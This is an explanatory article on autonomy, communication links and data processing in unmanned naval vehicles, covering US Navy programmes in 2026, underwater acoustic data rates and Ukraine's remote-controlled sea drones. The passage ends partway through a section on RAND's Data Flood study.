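# Autonomy, data processing and trust in unmanned naval vehicles

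## Unmanned naval vehicles and the choice of where to process and decide

Unmanned naval vehicles are boats, submersibles and aircraft that work at sea with no crew aboard. The smallest are submersibles that two people can lift, and the largest surface craft now on order are nearly 60 metres long. Navies want them mainly because they can go where a commander would hesitate to send sailors and stay there for a long time.

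Unmanned surface vehicles (USVs) typically scout ahead of crewed ships or carry extra sensors and weapons for them. In autumn 2026, the 145-ton trimaran Seahawk became the first medium USV to deploy with a carrier group when it left for the Middle East with the US aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts. Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao announced the deployment without naming the vessel, and the Navy did not identify it when asked by Vincent (2026, *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*). Leidos, which built Seahawk, had already named it in September, according to Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026).

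Unmanned underwater vehicles (UUVs) typically hunt mines, and Cao said in October that the Navy had used them to clear mines in the Strait of Hormuz. Unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs) mostly carry cameras and radar over water beyond the reach of a ship's own sensors, but the main job of the US Navy's MQ-25A Stingray is refuelling fighters in flight. The Theodore Roosevelt is the first carrier with a built-in centre to support the Stingray, Barrett (2026) reported in *USS Theodore Roosevelt becomes first carrier with built-in Unmanned Air Warfare Center*.

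All these craft have sensors that collect more data than their links can carry, and the links fail. "Communications will be disrupted," Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, told a conference in February (Janes, 2026). Designers can have people at the far end of the link interpret the data and decide what to do next, or they can put the computing aboard and let the vehicle do both. The second option makes sense only if people have good grounds to trust the vehicle.

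### Unmanned and autonomous

"Unmanned" describes where the crew is, while "autonomous" describes how much the vehicle can choose its own actions, within set limits, based on what it senses. A radio-controlled boat is unmanned and has no autonomy, while a crewed fighter on autopilot has a little. The two words are often used together, which causes confusion. A photo caption in *Navy prepares to add new sea drones and vendors to online marketplace* (Harper, 2026) describes Seahawk as fully unmanned and autonomous and, in the same sentence, as "operated by" a squadron. Both can be true, because sailors can give a vessel its task and supervise it without steering it.

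Under remote control, a person steers the vehicle or works its sensors over a link, moment by moment. Under supervisory control, the person sets goals and handles exceptions while the vehicle carries out the steps. A second set of terms concerns permission for a particular action. With a human in the loop, the system needs a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the action.

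The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) is two decades old, and its survey of the technology is now history, but its definitions still work. It reproduces a four-level scale from an American programme for unmanned combat aircraft:

- In manual operation, the operator directs every mission function.
- In management by consent, the system recommends actions and prompts the operator for decisions at key points.
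- In management by exception, the system acts when there is too little time for a person to intervene, but the operator can override or cancel within set time limits.
- In full autonomy, the system acts and the operator merely receives alerts.

The second level roughly corresponds to a human in the loop, and the third to a human on the loop. At the third level, unlike the fourth, the operator can intervene, but at sea this requires a communications link. If the link drops, a vehicle with a human on the loop continues with the human out of the loop, unless its designers programmed it to hold back. A vehicle with a human in the loop instead waits for an approval that cannot arrive.

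A machine does not need to be intelligent to operate without a human in the loop. The Council classes guided weapons as "scripted" systems, which follow a preplanned script with no human interaction after launch. People have long used machines with that kind of independence. The newer question is how far to trust a vehicle that interprets what it finds and changes its plan.

### Three arrangements

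Suppose a vehicle is surveying a strait for mines with sonar. Its designers have three broad options.

The vehicle can send its raw sonar data to people, who interpret them (perhaps with their own software) and tell it what to do. This needs a steady, high-bandwidth link and a lot of operator attention, but little trust in the vehicle beyond confidence that its steering and sensors work. Such remote control can be very effective in war as long as the link holds. Ukraine's explosive USVs, which have damaged and sunk ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, have relied heavily on it, sending video over a satellite link to a distant pilot who steers the boat.

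Alternatively, the vehicle can interpret the data aboard and send only the results. Automatic target recognition (ATR) software finds and classifies contacts, the objects in the sensor data that may need identifying, and the vehicle transmits a position and a label for each, perhaps with a small image. This needs only a low-bandwidth link, and the operator reviews a list instead of a stream of data. But the operator never sees what the software discarded, and so must trust it not to miss contacts as well as to report them correctly. The National Research Council describes an April 2003 Navy demonstration in which a UUV detected surface threats and sent their type, location and bearing to a submarine, which passed them on to the rest of the battle group.

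In the third arrangement, the vehicle interprets the data and acts on them. It might turn back for a second look at a contact, reroute around it or, in the extreme case, place a charge beside it. It can work for hours without a link to the operator, whose work shifts to setting goals and limits before launch and handling exceptions afterwards. People must now trust the vehicle's choices, including some they will learn about only when it is too late to change them.

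According to the Council, a more autonomous vehicle needs more processing, sensing and self-monitoring, but less communication and fewer operating staff. UUVs often cannot communicate at all, so even in 2005 they were more autonomous than UAVs.

Speed is another argument for the third arrangement. A vehicle that replans quickly can cover more objectives before its fuel or battery runs out, so the Council expected a short-endurance craft with fast planning to match a long-endurance craft with slow planning, though it added that the technology did not yet exist. It also raised two concerns about this arrangement that remain today: how the system copes with events its designers did not anticipate, and unexpected behaviour that emerges once the software is making decisions.

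Few vehicles fit one arrangement throughout a mission. The Council mainly argued that designers can choose a different degree of autonomy for each activity, such as launch, transit, search or recovery. It therefore rejected any single number for a vehicle's autonomy, pointing out that a thermostat is fully autonomous but does only one simple thing. The Army's scale at the time had ten levels and the combat aircraft programme's had four, and their middle levels did not correspond.

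Seahawk is an example of this mixture. According to Leidos, as reported by Naval Today, the vessel avoids collisions in line with the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, and routes itself around areas its operators marked as closed. It can switch to another communications path when the main one fails. It has also held its track without GPS while following waypoints that people set. Its steering belongs to the third arrangement, but a person decides where it goes. The same vessel could also carry a radar that sends raw data to analysts on a destroyer.

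Weapons would call for another separate choice. The US Department of Defense policy *Autonomy in weapon systems* requires a system to keep an engagement within the limits its commander and operator intended, or else to break it off or get further operator input. So it is usually better to ask which functions are autonomous, under what limits and with what communications link, than whether the vehicle is autonomous.

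### Two kinds of trust

People who say they trust or distrust these vehicles may be judging whether a vehicle is effective, which includes whether it will find the mine, avoid the ferry and return. Or they may be judging whether it will behave ethically and lawfully, which includes whether it will refrain from attacking a fishing boat or a surrendering crew, and whether an identifiable person will answer for what it does.

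Either can be true without the other. A USV could hit every boat it aimed at and still be dangerous if some of them were fishing boats. A UUV that only maps the seabed raises few ethical questions but may still be useless. Vincent mentions that in the summer of 2026 the Navy used a Corsair, a USV made by Saronic, to rescue the pilot and gunner of a downed helicopter in the Strait of Hormuz. The rescue is decent evidence, though from only one case, that such a boat can help people in the water, but it doesn't show whether the boat's software could tell a combatant from a bystander.

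The two kinds of trust also need different evidence. Engineers can test a vehicle many times and count the mines it found and the ships it failed to avoid. These counts also help with ethics, because some ethical failures, such as mistaking a trawler for a warship, begin as recognition errors. But test results cannot settle whether an attack was worth the harm to civilians, or who is responsible when nobody aboard made the decision.

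In both cases, trust differs from trustworthiness, which is how well the system actually performs and keeps to its limits, whatever people believe about it. The aim is calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches the system's trustworthiness in the current conditions. People who rely on the vehicle too much let its errors go unchecked, while those who rely on it too little redo its work and lose the savings in data-link use and labour. In 2005 the Council found that weather, lighting and viewing angle limited most target-recognition methods, so a level of trust that suited a clear day could be badly wrong by evening.

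### The state of play in late 2026

The US Navy's current plans are based on the Fighting Instructions, a strategy that Admiral Caudle issued in February 2026. It treats unmanned craft as a hedge, a force the Navy can build up quickly to "augment the main battle force by solving specific shortfalls" (quoted in JED's *US Navy Fighting Instructions emphasize EMSO*, 2026). A Navy summary lists autonomous systems for denying sea areas to an enemy and controlling the seabed.

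In April two officials explained to a Senate subcommittee what this means for USVs. In *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, Gassler and Trinque (2026) compared USVs to the Navy's Scouting Force of a century ago. USVs would scout, screen, harass and wear down the enemy, and accept risks that a crewed ship should not. Crewed ships would keep command and control of them even in the hardest combat conditions. That promise is in tension with Caudle's warning about communications, since control from another ship also needs a link.

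The two officials also described the Navy's new way of buying medium USVs. It had cancelled its previous USV competition, a merger of two earlier programmes, and opened a marketplace in which companies offer existing designs and accept much of the development risk. Companies that pass a test at sea receive $15 million and become eligible for orders without further competition. The U.S. Navy (2026) named seven companies for the tests in May. According to The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026), the vessel had to be able to travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots through waves of up to about eight feet, with as much as 25 metric tons of payload. At that speed, it would cover the distance in a little over four days with nobody aboard.

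The Navy placed orders within four months, buying ten vessels each from Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic at the end of September. They cost an average of $40 million apiece, and the first is due before the end of September 2027, according to Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026). These orders alone would meet the goal of growing from four vessels to 30 by 2030, which C4ISRNET's *US Navy selects companies for at sea MUSV prototype testing* (2026) described in June. Ceder's *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (2026) reports that all seven companies completed the tests, but Naval Today's article accounts for only six. A second call for designs opened on 23 September. The Maritime Executive's *Saildrone Wins Court Challenge to USN’s New Procurement Evaluation Program* (2026) reports that Saildrone, another contender, won a court order in October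 requiring the Navy to reconsider its exclusion.

The tests examined how well each vessel perceived its surroundings, whether it followed the COLREGs, and whether it could complete a long mission. These all measure effectiveness, and a few months is a short time to judge reliability. *Prototype Warfare* makes the related complaint that a long voyage demonstrates engineering, but only repeated work alongside the fleet will teach commanders how to use such a vessel when communications degrade.

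The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, blamed the slow progress mostly on the Navy's organisation. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), released in June, is the public version of a classified report from March 2025 that drew on interviews with more than 200 officials. GAO found that senior leaders changed often, and priorities changed with them. Because offices were organised around ships, submarines or aircraft, unmanned craft had to compete for money with the big crewed programmes, which left little for sensors and software that every kind of vehicle could share. The Navy also fixed the requirements for its large USV and its extra-large UUV at the start, whereas commercial developers refine theirs as they test. A 2021 Navy plan had called for a different approach, but four years later the Navy had not carried it out.

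The marketplace addresses part of this criticism, since GAO finished its work before the marketplace existed. Later events support GAO's finding about leadership, however. *Navy removes the head of its drone program* (Barrett, 2026) reports that in August the Navy removed Rebecca Gassler, who had been in charge of buying robotic systems for eight months and was one of the two officials who testified in April. The Navy also set up a new office that reports directly to its top civilian leadership. The public version of GAO's report leaves out classified details about the vehicles and their technology, so it explains why programmes stalled but not how well the autonomy worked.

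A larger reorganisation may follow. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single four-star headquarters for all the services' drone efforts. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach initial capability by 1 October. The new command needs legislation, though the memo's signatories wrote that the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

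Belgium and the Netherlands took a narrower approach in 2019, when they jointly ordered twelve minehunting ships and the unmanned vehicles that work from them. The ships are meant to stay outside the minefield while the vehicles go in, so the two navies could design the ships, the vehicles and the links between them around one task from the start.

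## Communication links and what can leave the vehicle

The crews of the Belgian and Dutch ships will learn what their vehicles have found only as fast as the links allow. A boat with a good satellite terminal can receive data more than a million times faster than a submersible can send them on the slowest setting of its acoustic modem. Engineers give these rates in bits per second, and eight bits make a byte.

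### Radio and satellites above the water

The simplest link for a boat or aircraft is a radio signal that travels straight from one antenna to another. It can carry millions of bits per second, enough for live video, and the signal arrives within a thousandth of a second. Its range ends near the horizon, where the curve of the Earth blocks the path. A common rule of thumb gives that distance in kilometres as

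$$d \approx 4.1\,(\sqrt{h_1}+\sqrt{h_2})$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. A boat with its antenna one metre above the water can therefore reach a ship's 25-metre mast from about 25 km away. The hull of the Magura V5, one of Ukraine's explosive USVs, rises only half a metre above the waterline, according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review. This makes the boat hard to see on radar, but it also leaves little height for an antenna.

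A relay can extend the range. An aircraft at 3,000 metres could reach the same boat from about 230 km away. Gassler and Trinque listed communication relays among the equipment that the US Navy wants to fit into shipping containers for its medium USVs to carry. Russian forces support long-range drones with mesh networks, in which each radio passes on its neighbours' messages, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. But a relay has to stay in position, where an enemy can shoot at it, and losing it may cut off every vehicle that depends on it.

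Satellites largely remove the horizon problem. Many communications satellites orbit about 36,000 km up, so a signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to travel up and back down, and a command and its reply take about half a second. Starlink, run by the American company SpaceX, has close to 10,000 satellites only a few hundred kilometres up. Robotics Press' *Pentagon’s Starlink Dependency Exposes Single-Point Failure in Autonomous Systems Architecture* gives Starlink about 150 million bits per second and a delay of 20 to 40 milliseconds, against 2 to 10 million bits per second and 500 to 800 milliseconds for military satellites. These figures are rough, but the delays are consistent with the distances. A boat travelling at 42 knots, which the Magura V5 can reach, covers about 11 metres in half a second and less than one metre in 40 milliseconds, so the delay matters to anyone steering it.

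Heavy rain weakens satellite signals at higher frequencies, and waves can tilt a small boat's antenna or block its view of the sky. An enemy can jam the link with radio noise. The network may also run short of capacity or fail without any attack.

### Why radio fails in sea water

None of this helps a submerged vehicle. Sea water conducts electricity, so a radio wave that enters it drives small currents, which turn the wave's energy into heat. In typical sea water, the wave's strength falls to about 37% over every $250/\sqrt{f}$ metres, where $f$ is the frequency in hertz. That distance is 2.5 metres at 10,000 hertz and 25 centimetres at a million hertz. The formula doesn't hold at the much higher frequencies of Wi-Fi. Sea water absorbs a Wi-Fi signal completely within about ten centimetres, according to Hydro International's *Underwater Communications and the Level of Autonomy of AUVs* (AUV,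 for autonomous underwater vehicle, is the usual civilian term for a UUV).

Navies reach submerged submarines with very low radio frequencies, but the band is so narrow that it carries only slow text, not speech, according to *CDMA for Underwater Acoustic Communication* (2021). A UUV might receive orders this way but could not reply, because the transmitting antennas are far too big for it to carry.

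Light works better, but only over very short distances. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024), a survey, describes an optical modem that sends up to 10 million bits per second at a range of up to 50 metres. Optical links can reach about 100 metres in clear water, but murky water and sunlight shorten them. They are useful if a vehicle can come close to a docking station or to another craft that collects its data.

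Remotely operated vehicles, the tethered machines common in the offshore industry, get power and a fast data link through a cable, but their ship has to stay nearby. The towed system that searched for the missing airliner MH370 needed 8,000 metres of cable, according to Hydro International. Sound is the only practical choice for a free-swimming vehicle more than about 100 metres from its receiver.

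### Sound, and why its data rate falls with range

Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, over four times its speed in air, and low-frequency sound can cross tens of kilometres. An acoustic modem turns a digital message into sound, and a second modem turns the sound back into a digital message.

The main limit is that water absorbs high frequencies much more strongly than low ones. *Topology Control for Energy-Efficient Localization in Mobile Underwater Sensor Networks* (2018) uses a standard model of the loss. In decibels, where every 10 means a tenfold drop in power, and leaving out a constant, it comes to

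$$\text{loss} = 15\log_{10}R + \alpha(f)\,\frac{R}{1000}$$

where $R$ is the distance in metres. The first term describes the sound spreading out, and is the same for every frequency. The second is absorption, and here the frequency matters a great deal. Thorp's formula, which the paper uses for $\alpha$, gives about 0.2 decibels per kilometre at 3 kHz, 6 at 25 kHz and 34 at 100 kHz.

Over one kilometre, absorption removes about three quarters of the power of a 25 kHz signal, a loss a modem can tolerate. Over ten kilometres, less than a millionth of the power remains, while a 3 kHz signal still keeps well over half. Long links therefore have to use low frequencies, where little bandwidth is available. The same paper gives the usable bandwidth as a few hundred kHz for distances below 100 metres, about 10 kHz for one to ten kilometres, and only a few kHz beyond that.

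A narrower band carries less data. Shannon's formula for the highest error-free rate on a noisy channel is $C = B\log_2(1+S/N)$, where $B$ is the width of the band and $S/N$ is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A longer range reduces both $B$ and $S/N$. Lucani, Stojanovic and Médard (2008), in *On the Relationship between Transmission Power and Capacity*, point out that underwater sound differs from radio on land because its bandwidth depends on distance. Moving to lower frequencies doesn't solve the problem, because background noise in the sea is strongest there.

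*Multi-Band Acoustic Modem for the Communications and Navigation Aid AUV* (Freitag, Grund and colleagues, 2014) describes a design, funded by the US Navy two decades ago, that gave one vehicle two kinds of modem. One worked at 20 to 30 kHz for communicating with nearby UUVs, and the other at 3 to 5 kHz for submarines and destroyers farther away. Earlier tests in the lower band had exceeded 20 km, but with a much more powerful sound source than the vehicle could carry.

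Even a loud signal may be unreadable. Sound reflects off the surface and the seabed, so several copies of a message arrive at slightly different times and blur together. Layers of water at different temperatures bend sound, leaving shadow zones it does not reach. A vehicle travelling at 1.5 metres per second moves at a thousandth of the speed of sound in water, which is enough to shift the signal's pitch noticeably, but that speed is negligible compared with the speed of radio waves. Hydro International's *Can I Communicate with My AUV?* also lists noise from the vehicle's own propeller and from passing ships as a problem. In one recording, a ship's noise covered the entire communication band at its closest approach.

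That article also warns that ranges at sea can be much shorter than vendors advertise, and recent field equipment gives reason to believe this. The 2024 survey gives a rate of about 20,000 bits per second for ranges of one to five kilometres. But *An Asynchronous Triggered MAC Protocol for Underwater Acoustic Networks* (2026) describes a modem, used in lake and coastal trials, that sends 1,000 bits per second over a stable range of 5.5 kilometres. The modems in *Is DRL-based MAC Ready for Underwater Acoustic Networks?* (2026) send 100 bits per second and need about five seconds between transmissions.

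Vehicles can get a better link by moving to a different position in the water. *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2026) describes the set-up of a trial off La Spezia, Italy, on 19 November 2025. Two UUVs started at random depths while an operator on a ship listened to their exchanges through a surface buoy. On the operator's signal, the vehicle looked for the depth where sound travels slowest, because sound bends towards that layer and can follow it for long distances. The buoy carried messages out of the water using an acoustic modem below the surface and a Wi-Fi link to the ship above. A USV can do the same job and follow the UUV. The UUV can also surface and use radio or a satellite itself, but this interrupts its work and it might be seen.

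### A ten-hour survey through an acoustic modem

Suppose a UUV surveys the seabed for ten hours with a sonar that produces one megabyte per second, an illustrative rate. It would collect 36 gigabytes, or 288 billion bits. Sending all of it at 5,000 bits per second, a good rate for an acoustic modem, would take about 667 days. Sending a 200-byte report of one contact, with its position, time, size and a label from recognition software, would take about a third of a second.

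Real sonars can produce much less data. In *Transmission of images by unmanned underwater vehicles*, Danckaers and Seto (2019) put the data from a 30-minute survey at about 80 megabytes using side-scan sonar, which builds up a picture of the seabed on both sides of the vehicle. At their modem's top rate of 5,388 bits per second, sending that data would still take 33 hours.

The table below applies the same arithmetic to several distances. The data rates come from Hydro International's list of typical results in shallow water, except the rate for the 5.5 km modem, which comes from *An Asynchronous Triggered MAC Protocol for Underwater Acoustic Networks*.

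| Range | Data rate (bit/s) | Sound delay, one way | 200-byte report | 200 kB image | 36 GB survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 km | 40,000 | 0.2 s | 0.04 s | 40 s | 83 days |
| 2 km | 6,700 | 1.3 s | 0.2 s | 4 min | 498 days |
| 5 km | 2,400 | 3.3 s | 0.7 s | 11 min | 3.8 years |
| 5.5 km | 1,000 | 3.7 s | 1.6 s | 27 min | 9 years |
| 90 km | 500 | 60 s | 3.2 s | 53 min | 18 years |

These times are optimistic because they leave out lost messages, pauses between transmissions and the need to share the acoustic channel with other vehicles. Two modems that transmit at once can interfere with each other. Danckaers and Seto also found that larger packets were less likely to arrive, which made the slowest settings the most reliable. At their slowest setting, 80 bits per second, a 200 kB image would take more than five and a half hours to send.

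Compression helps, but not nearly enough to send everything. The method in *Self-Supervised Compression and Artifact Correction for Streaming Underwater Imaging Sonar* (2025) cuts the bandwidth that sonar video needs by more than 80%. An 80% cut would reduce 667 days to 133.

A more promising approach is to send only small images around objects that might be mines, so that a person can check them before the vehicle comes home. Danckaers and Seto did this in several sea trials using vector quantisation, in which the vehicle and the receiver hold the same library of small image tiles. The vehicle divides its picture into tiles, finds the closest match for each in the library, and sends the index numbers of those matches. The receiver then uses them to rebuild an approximate picture. They report that trained operators could recognise targets as well in the rebuilt images as in the originals,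 though they say a proper study of operators was beyond the scope of the work. They aimed for a range of only 200 metres, so a surface boat would have to stay close.

Newer methods send even less and let a generative model fill in the rest. In *Cross-Modal Semantic Successive Refinement for Generative Image Communication over Underwater Acoustic Channels* (2026), Pei, Wang and colleagues send a text description of the image and compact visual features, and a model at the receiving end generates a new image from them. They tested this in simulation, with everyday photographs and recorded channel conditions. They acknowledge that generated details may differ from the original when too little visual information gets through. This is a serious problem for mine hunting, because an operator trying to tell a mine from an oil drum would be better off with a blurred picture than with a sharp one whose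 details the model made up. *Semantic Communication for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) makes a similar point about archaeology, where a reconstructed image does not count as evidence, and suggests letting operators request the raw data when a summary is ambiguous.

The vehicle can also send coordinates or status data instead of an image. In *Above and Below* (2026), a UUV helps a surface boat build a shared map by sending only the coordinates of genuine sonar returns, at eight bytes each, or the corners of the patches they form. Freitag and colleagues fitted a vehicle's position, depth, heading, speed and estimated error into 32 bytes, with latitude and longitude given to the nearest ten centimetres anywhere on Earth. Even at 80 bits per second, such a message takes about three seconds to send.

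Raw sonar data mostly stay on the vehicle until someone recovers it and downloads them. Until then, people ashore have only a list of contacts and perhaps a few poor images.

### Steering by sound and staying silent

Sound takes two seconds to travel 3 km through water. An operator at that distance therefore sees an obstacle two seconds late, and the command to turn takes another two seconds to reach the vehicle. Even if the operator reacted instantly, a vehicle moving at two metres per second would travel eight metres in that time and could pass or hit the object it was meant to inspect.

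Hydro International compares this to driving a rover on Mars, and argues that the delay would rule out remote control even with enough bandwidth. Schneider (2013), in *Advances in Integrating Autonomy with Acoustic Communications*, blames the low data rate. At 3 km the data rate looks like the bigger obstacle. A slow vehicle could creep forward and wait for each command, but at 5,000 bits per second its operator would get a 200 kB image only about every five minutes.

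The messages that Freitag and colleagues planned for included short commands to abort a mission or return to a contact for a closer look, neither of which needs split-second timing. An acoustic link can therefore support supervisory control. It can also support a human in the loop if the vehicle can wait for an answer and the person can decide from the little information it sends.

A vehicle with a working link sometimes shouldn't use it, because any transmission reveals to a listener that something is there, and several receivers can be used to work out where. A narrow beam aimed at a satellite is harder to intercept than a radio signal sent in all directions, but sound is difficult to confine. The main modem that Freitag and colleagues used transmitted equally in every horizontal direction, so an enemy's hydrophone would have had much the same chance of detecting it as a friendly one at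 the same distance. Listening doesn't reveal the vehicle, so a commander can send it orders while it is under instructions not to reply. The vehicle then sends its reports once it has moved somewhere safer. A data rate measured in a trial may therefore be far higher than a navy would use near an enemy.

### The US Navy's satellite problems in 2025

Most of these limits do not apply to surface boats, but the US Navy still lost contact with its boats in peacetime tests. *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by MarineLink, reports these losses of contact and draws on internal Navy documents.

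In April 2025 the Navy ran a series of tests in California with unmanned boats and flying drones. Controlling several of them at once used so much data that Starlink had trouble providing a solid connection. The Navy wrote in its safety report that "Starlink reliance exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load", and also blamed radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat. Connections were also intermittent in more tests that summer, for reasons that were not immediately clear.

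In August, a worldwide Starlink outage left about two dozen unmanned boats adrift off the California coast and stopped the test for almost an hour.

The two failures need different remedies. In April, sending less data from each boat, such as a list of contacts instead of video, would have helped. It would not have helped in August, when there was no connection at all. The boats then needed either a second route for their messages, like Seahawk's, or the ability to keep operating without a connection. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told Reuters that the department uses several resilient systems for its broader network, but the Pentagon did not answer questions about the drone test.

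Bryan Clark, who studies autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, thinks the Navy should accept the risk because Starlink is cheap and available almost everywhere. His view is reasonable for occasional accidental outages but harder to defend if an enemy can cause an outage during an attack.

Operating without a link also carries risks. In an August 2025 Reuters report on the programme, Jeans described two accidents in Navy tests that summer. In one, a drone boat ran into another that had stalled. In the other, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on a mix of software failures and human error.

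### Ukraine's remote-controlled boats

Ukraine's experience is the best argument for keeping a person at the controls. Its boats have sunk or damaged roughly a dozen Russian warships since 2022 and pushed the Black Sea Fleet's main operations east to Novorossiysk, according to Military Times' *Ukraine is launching strike drones from everything including Black Sea robo boats* (2026). Kasapoğlu (2026), in *From cloud to kill zone*, credits this success to two-way satellite links, including Starlink, which let operators steer and choose targets throughout a mission. Ukraine could also field remotely piloted boats sooner than fully autonomous ones, and human pilots adapted better to what they found.

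Two Ukrainian agencies run separate fleets. The SBU, the domestic security service, operates the Sea Baby from a van full of screens. In October 2025, Lukatsky and Gatopoulos saw a new version with a claimed range of 1,500 km (*Ukraine unveils upgraded sea drone for Black Sea strike missions*, 2025). Military intelligence operates the Magura boats from suitcase-sized consoles with joysticks and safety switches.

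By then, the boats had begun carrying other weapons. Ukrainian military intelligence said a Magura shot down a Russian fighter jet in May 2025, and in September sea drones launched small aircraft against the ports of Tuapse and Novorossiysk. Those aircraft trailed a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. In April 2026 an interceptor drone launched from a boat destroyed a Russian attack drone, which Kasapoğlu describes as the first engagement of its kind. TechRadar's *Ukraine’s naval drones are moving beyond ships* reports Ukraine's claim that aircraft from a Magura hit equipment of two Russian radar systems in Crimea in August. Other navies' exercises have also begun to include the boats, and US special forces used a Magura to sink a target ship off the Philippines in June.

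The Magura unit's success has limits that have little to do with communication links. In December 2025 its commander told reporters that the unit's dramatic strikes had probably reached a plateau, because Russian warships now rarely went more than 25 miles from port (*Sea drones are forcing Russia to retreat*, The Independent).

Russia's attempt to copy the boats shows how much they depend on Starlink. Euromaidan Press' *Russia planned major naval counteroffensive against Ukraine in 2026* reports that Russia had working prototypes by the summer of 2025 and struck the ship Simferopol in the Danube delta that August. SpaceX then blocked unauthorised Russian use of Starlink at the start of February 2026. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, says this wrecked a large naval drone campaign planned for the year, because Russia had no other way to control boats at long range.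 Beskrestnov is not a neutral observer, and the cut-off was not complete. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s sea drones run on smuggled Starlink* reports that he also said three Russian boats destroyed in June carried Starlink terminals. Ukraine could lose access too. Reuters reported in 2025 that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had once unexpectedly switched off access for Ukrainian troops trying to retake territory.

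Ukraine has responded by adding communication links and autonomy. The Magura W6P, a patrol version, uses several satellite channels to stay under control despite jamming, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new Magura W6P naval drone won’t kamikaze*. Kasapoğlu reports that experiments with automation are growing, especially in the last phase of an attack, when jamming is most likely to break the link. As of July 2026 the Sea Baby was still mainly remote-controlled, but Military Times says its AI-assisted navigation and targeting let it operate by itself when communications fail. The SBU also says the boats have AI to help tell friend from foe.

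It is less clear how much the software decides. The Magura commander described the search for targets as "part operator, part AI", and expected future boats to search independently and tell civilian vessels from military ones. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that AI in Ukrainian systems generally improves single functions, such as recognising or tracking a target, and typically does not find, select and attack a target by itself. Most public information about the boats' software comes from the services that use them and does not include error rates.

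The hardest case to interpret is the underwater attack of 15 December 2025, when the SBU's Sub Sea Baby, a UUV, struck a Russian submarine at its pier in Novorossiysk. Russia denied any damage, but satellite images showed a crater in the pier and the submarine sitting lower in the water. Military Times does not explain how the vehicle navigated there. While submerged, it could not have used the satellite link through which the SBU steers its surface boats.

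## Processing data near the operators

The pilot of a Ukrainian explosive boat steers by its live video and has no use for the images a second later. Surveillance data stay useful for longer and go to more people. A ship's captain, a fleet headquarters and an intelligence office on another continent may all want different information from the same flight. When people interpret the data, the right people have to receive them while the answer still matters.

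### From a question to an answer

The US Navy divides this work into five steps: tasking, collection, processing, exploitation and dissemination. For example, a commander might want to know which ships are waiting outside a port. In tasking, staff turn the question into orders for a particular aircraft and its sensors. Collection is the flight itself. In processing, computers turn radar echoes and encoded video into pictures that people can read, ideally labelled with the time and place. In exploitation, analysts find the ships in the pictures, identify them and compare them with other evidence, such as intercepted radio signals. In dissemination, the result is sent to the commander.

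Large patrol aircraft produce the heaviest data load. The US Navy's MQ-4C Triton can fly for more than 24 hours at a time, over 10 miles up, according to Navy Times' *Airborne Triton drone key to Navy's signal goals, Clapperton says* (2024). It sends its sensor data by direct radio or satellite to ground control stations, which pass the data to fleet operations centres and intelligence sites, according to the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, in 2016. Vice Admiral Craig Clapperton, who led the Navy's Fleet Cyber Command, said a Triton patrolling the Pacific communicates with centres in Hawaii, Maryland and Whidbey Island, Washington state.

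Ships, shore centres and remote data centres can each do part of the work. Sailors aboard a ship control the vehicles it has launched, watch for anything urgent and act on it. Shore centres have room for bigger teams, so they suit slower work such as combining several kinds of intelligence. A cloud, meaning storage and computing that many users share over a network, suits searches through large archives. Ships can also carry part of a cloud. A small Navy programme, ISR Lite, had demonstrated this by 2014, when the research organisation RAND published its study *Data Flood*.

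### What a computer aboard ship saves

Suppose a UAV sends video to a nearby ship at an illustrative rate of five million bits per second. Relaying that video to shore for a day would mean sending 54 gigabytes by satellite. RAND gave 40 million bits per second as the speed of a satellite channel for analysts at sea, so eight such videos would fill it. If the ship's computers and crew interpreted the video on board, they could send a thousand contact reports of 200 bytes each over the same channel in 0.04 seconds.

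Processing data near the operators saves time mostly by avoiding the wait for large files to transfer, which is much longer than the half-second lag of a high-orbit satellite. A one-gigabyte radar image would take 200 seconds to cross the 40-megabit-per-second channel, compared with about eight seconds on a one-gigabit-per-second shipboard network.

The difference in download time between ship and shore grows with the amount of data. RAND calculated that an analyst ashore with a very fast connection could download a terabyte (a thousand gigabytes) in about four minutes, while an analyst at sea would need about 61 hours. The Office of Naval Research estimated in 2012 that a Triton would collect 10 to 20 terabytes per mission. At RAND's rate for an analyst at sea, a ship would need 25 to 51 days to download the data from one flight.

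Much of that data might not leave the aircraft during the flight. The standard military data link that the National Research Council described in 2005 could carry only about three terabytes in 24 hours at its fastest setting. Better computers on the ship cannot process data that is still on the vehicle.

### RAND's *Data Flood*

The Navy asked RAND how its analysts could keep up with the data from surveillance craft and other sensors. *Data Flood* summarised two studies, one forecasting when the analysts would fall behind and the other comparing designs for the Navy's next intelligence-processing system. RAND found that as little as 5% of the data reached the analysts who needed it.

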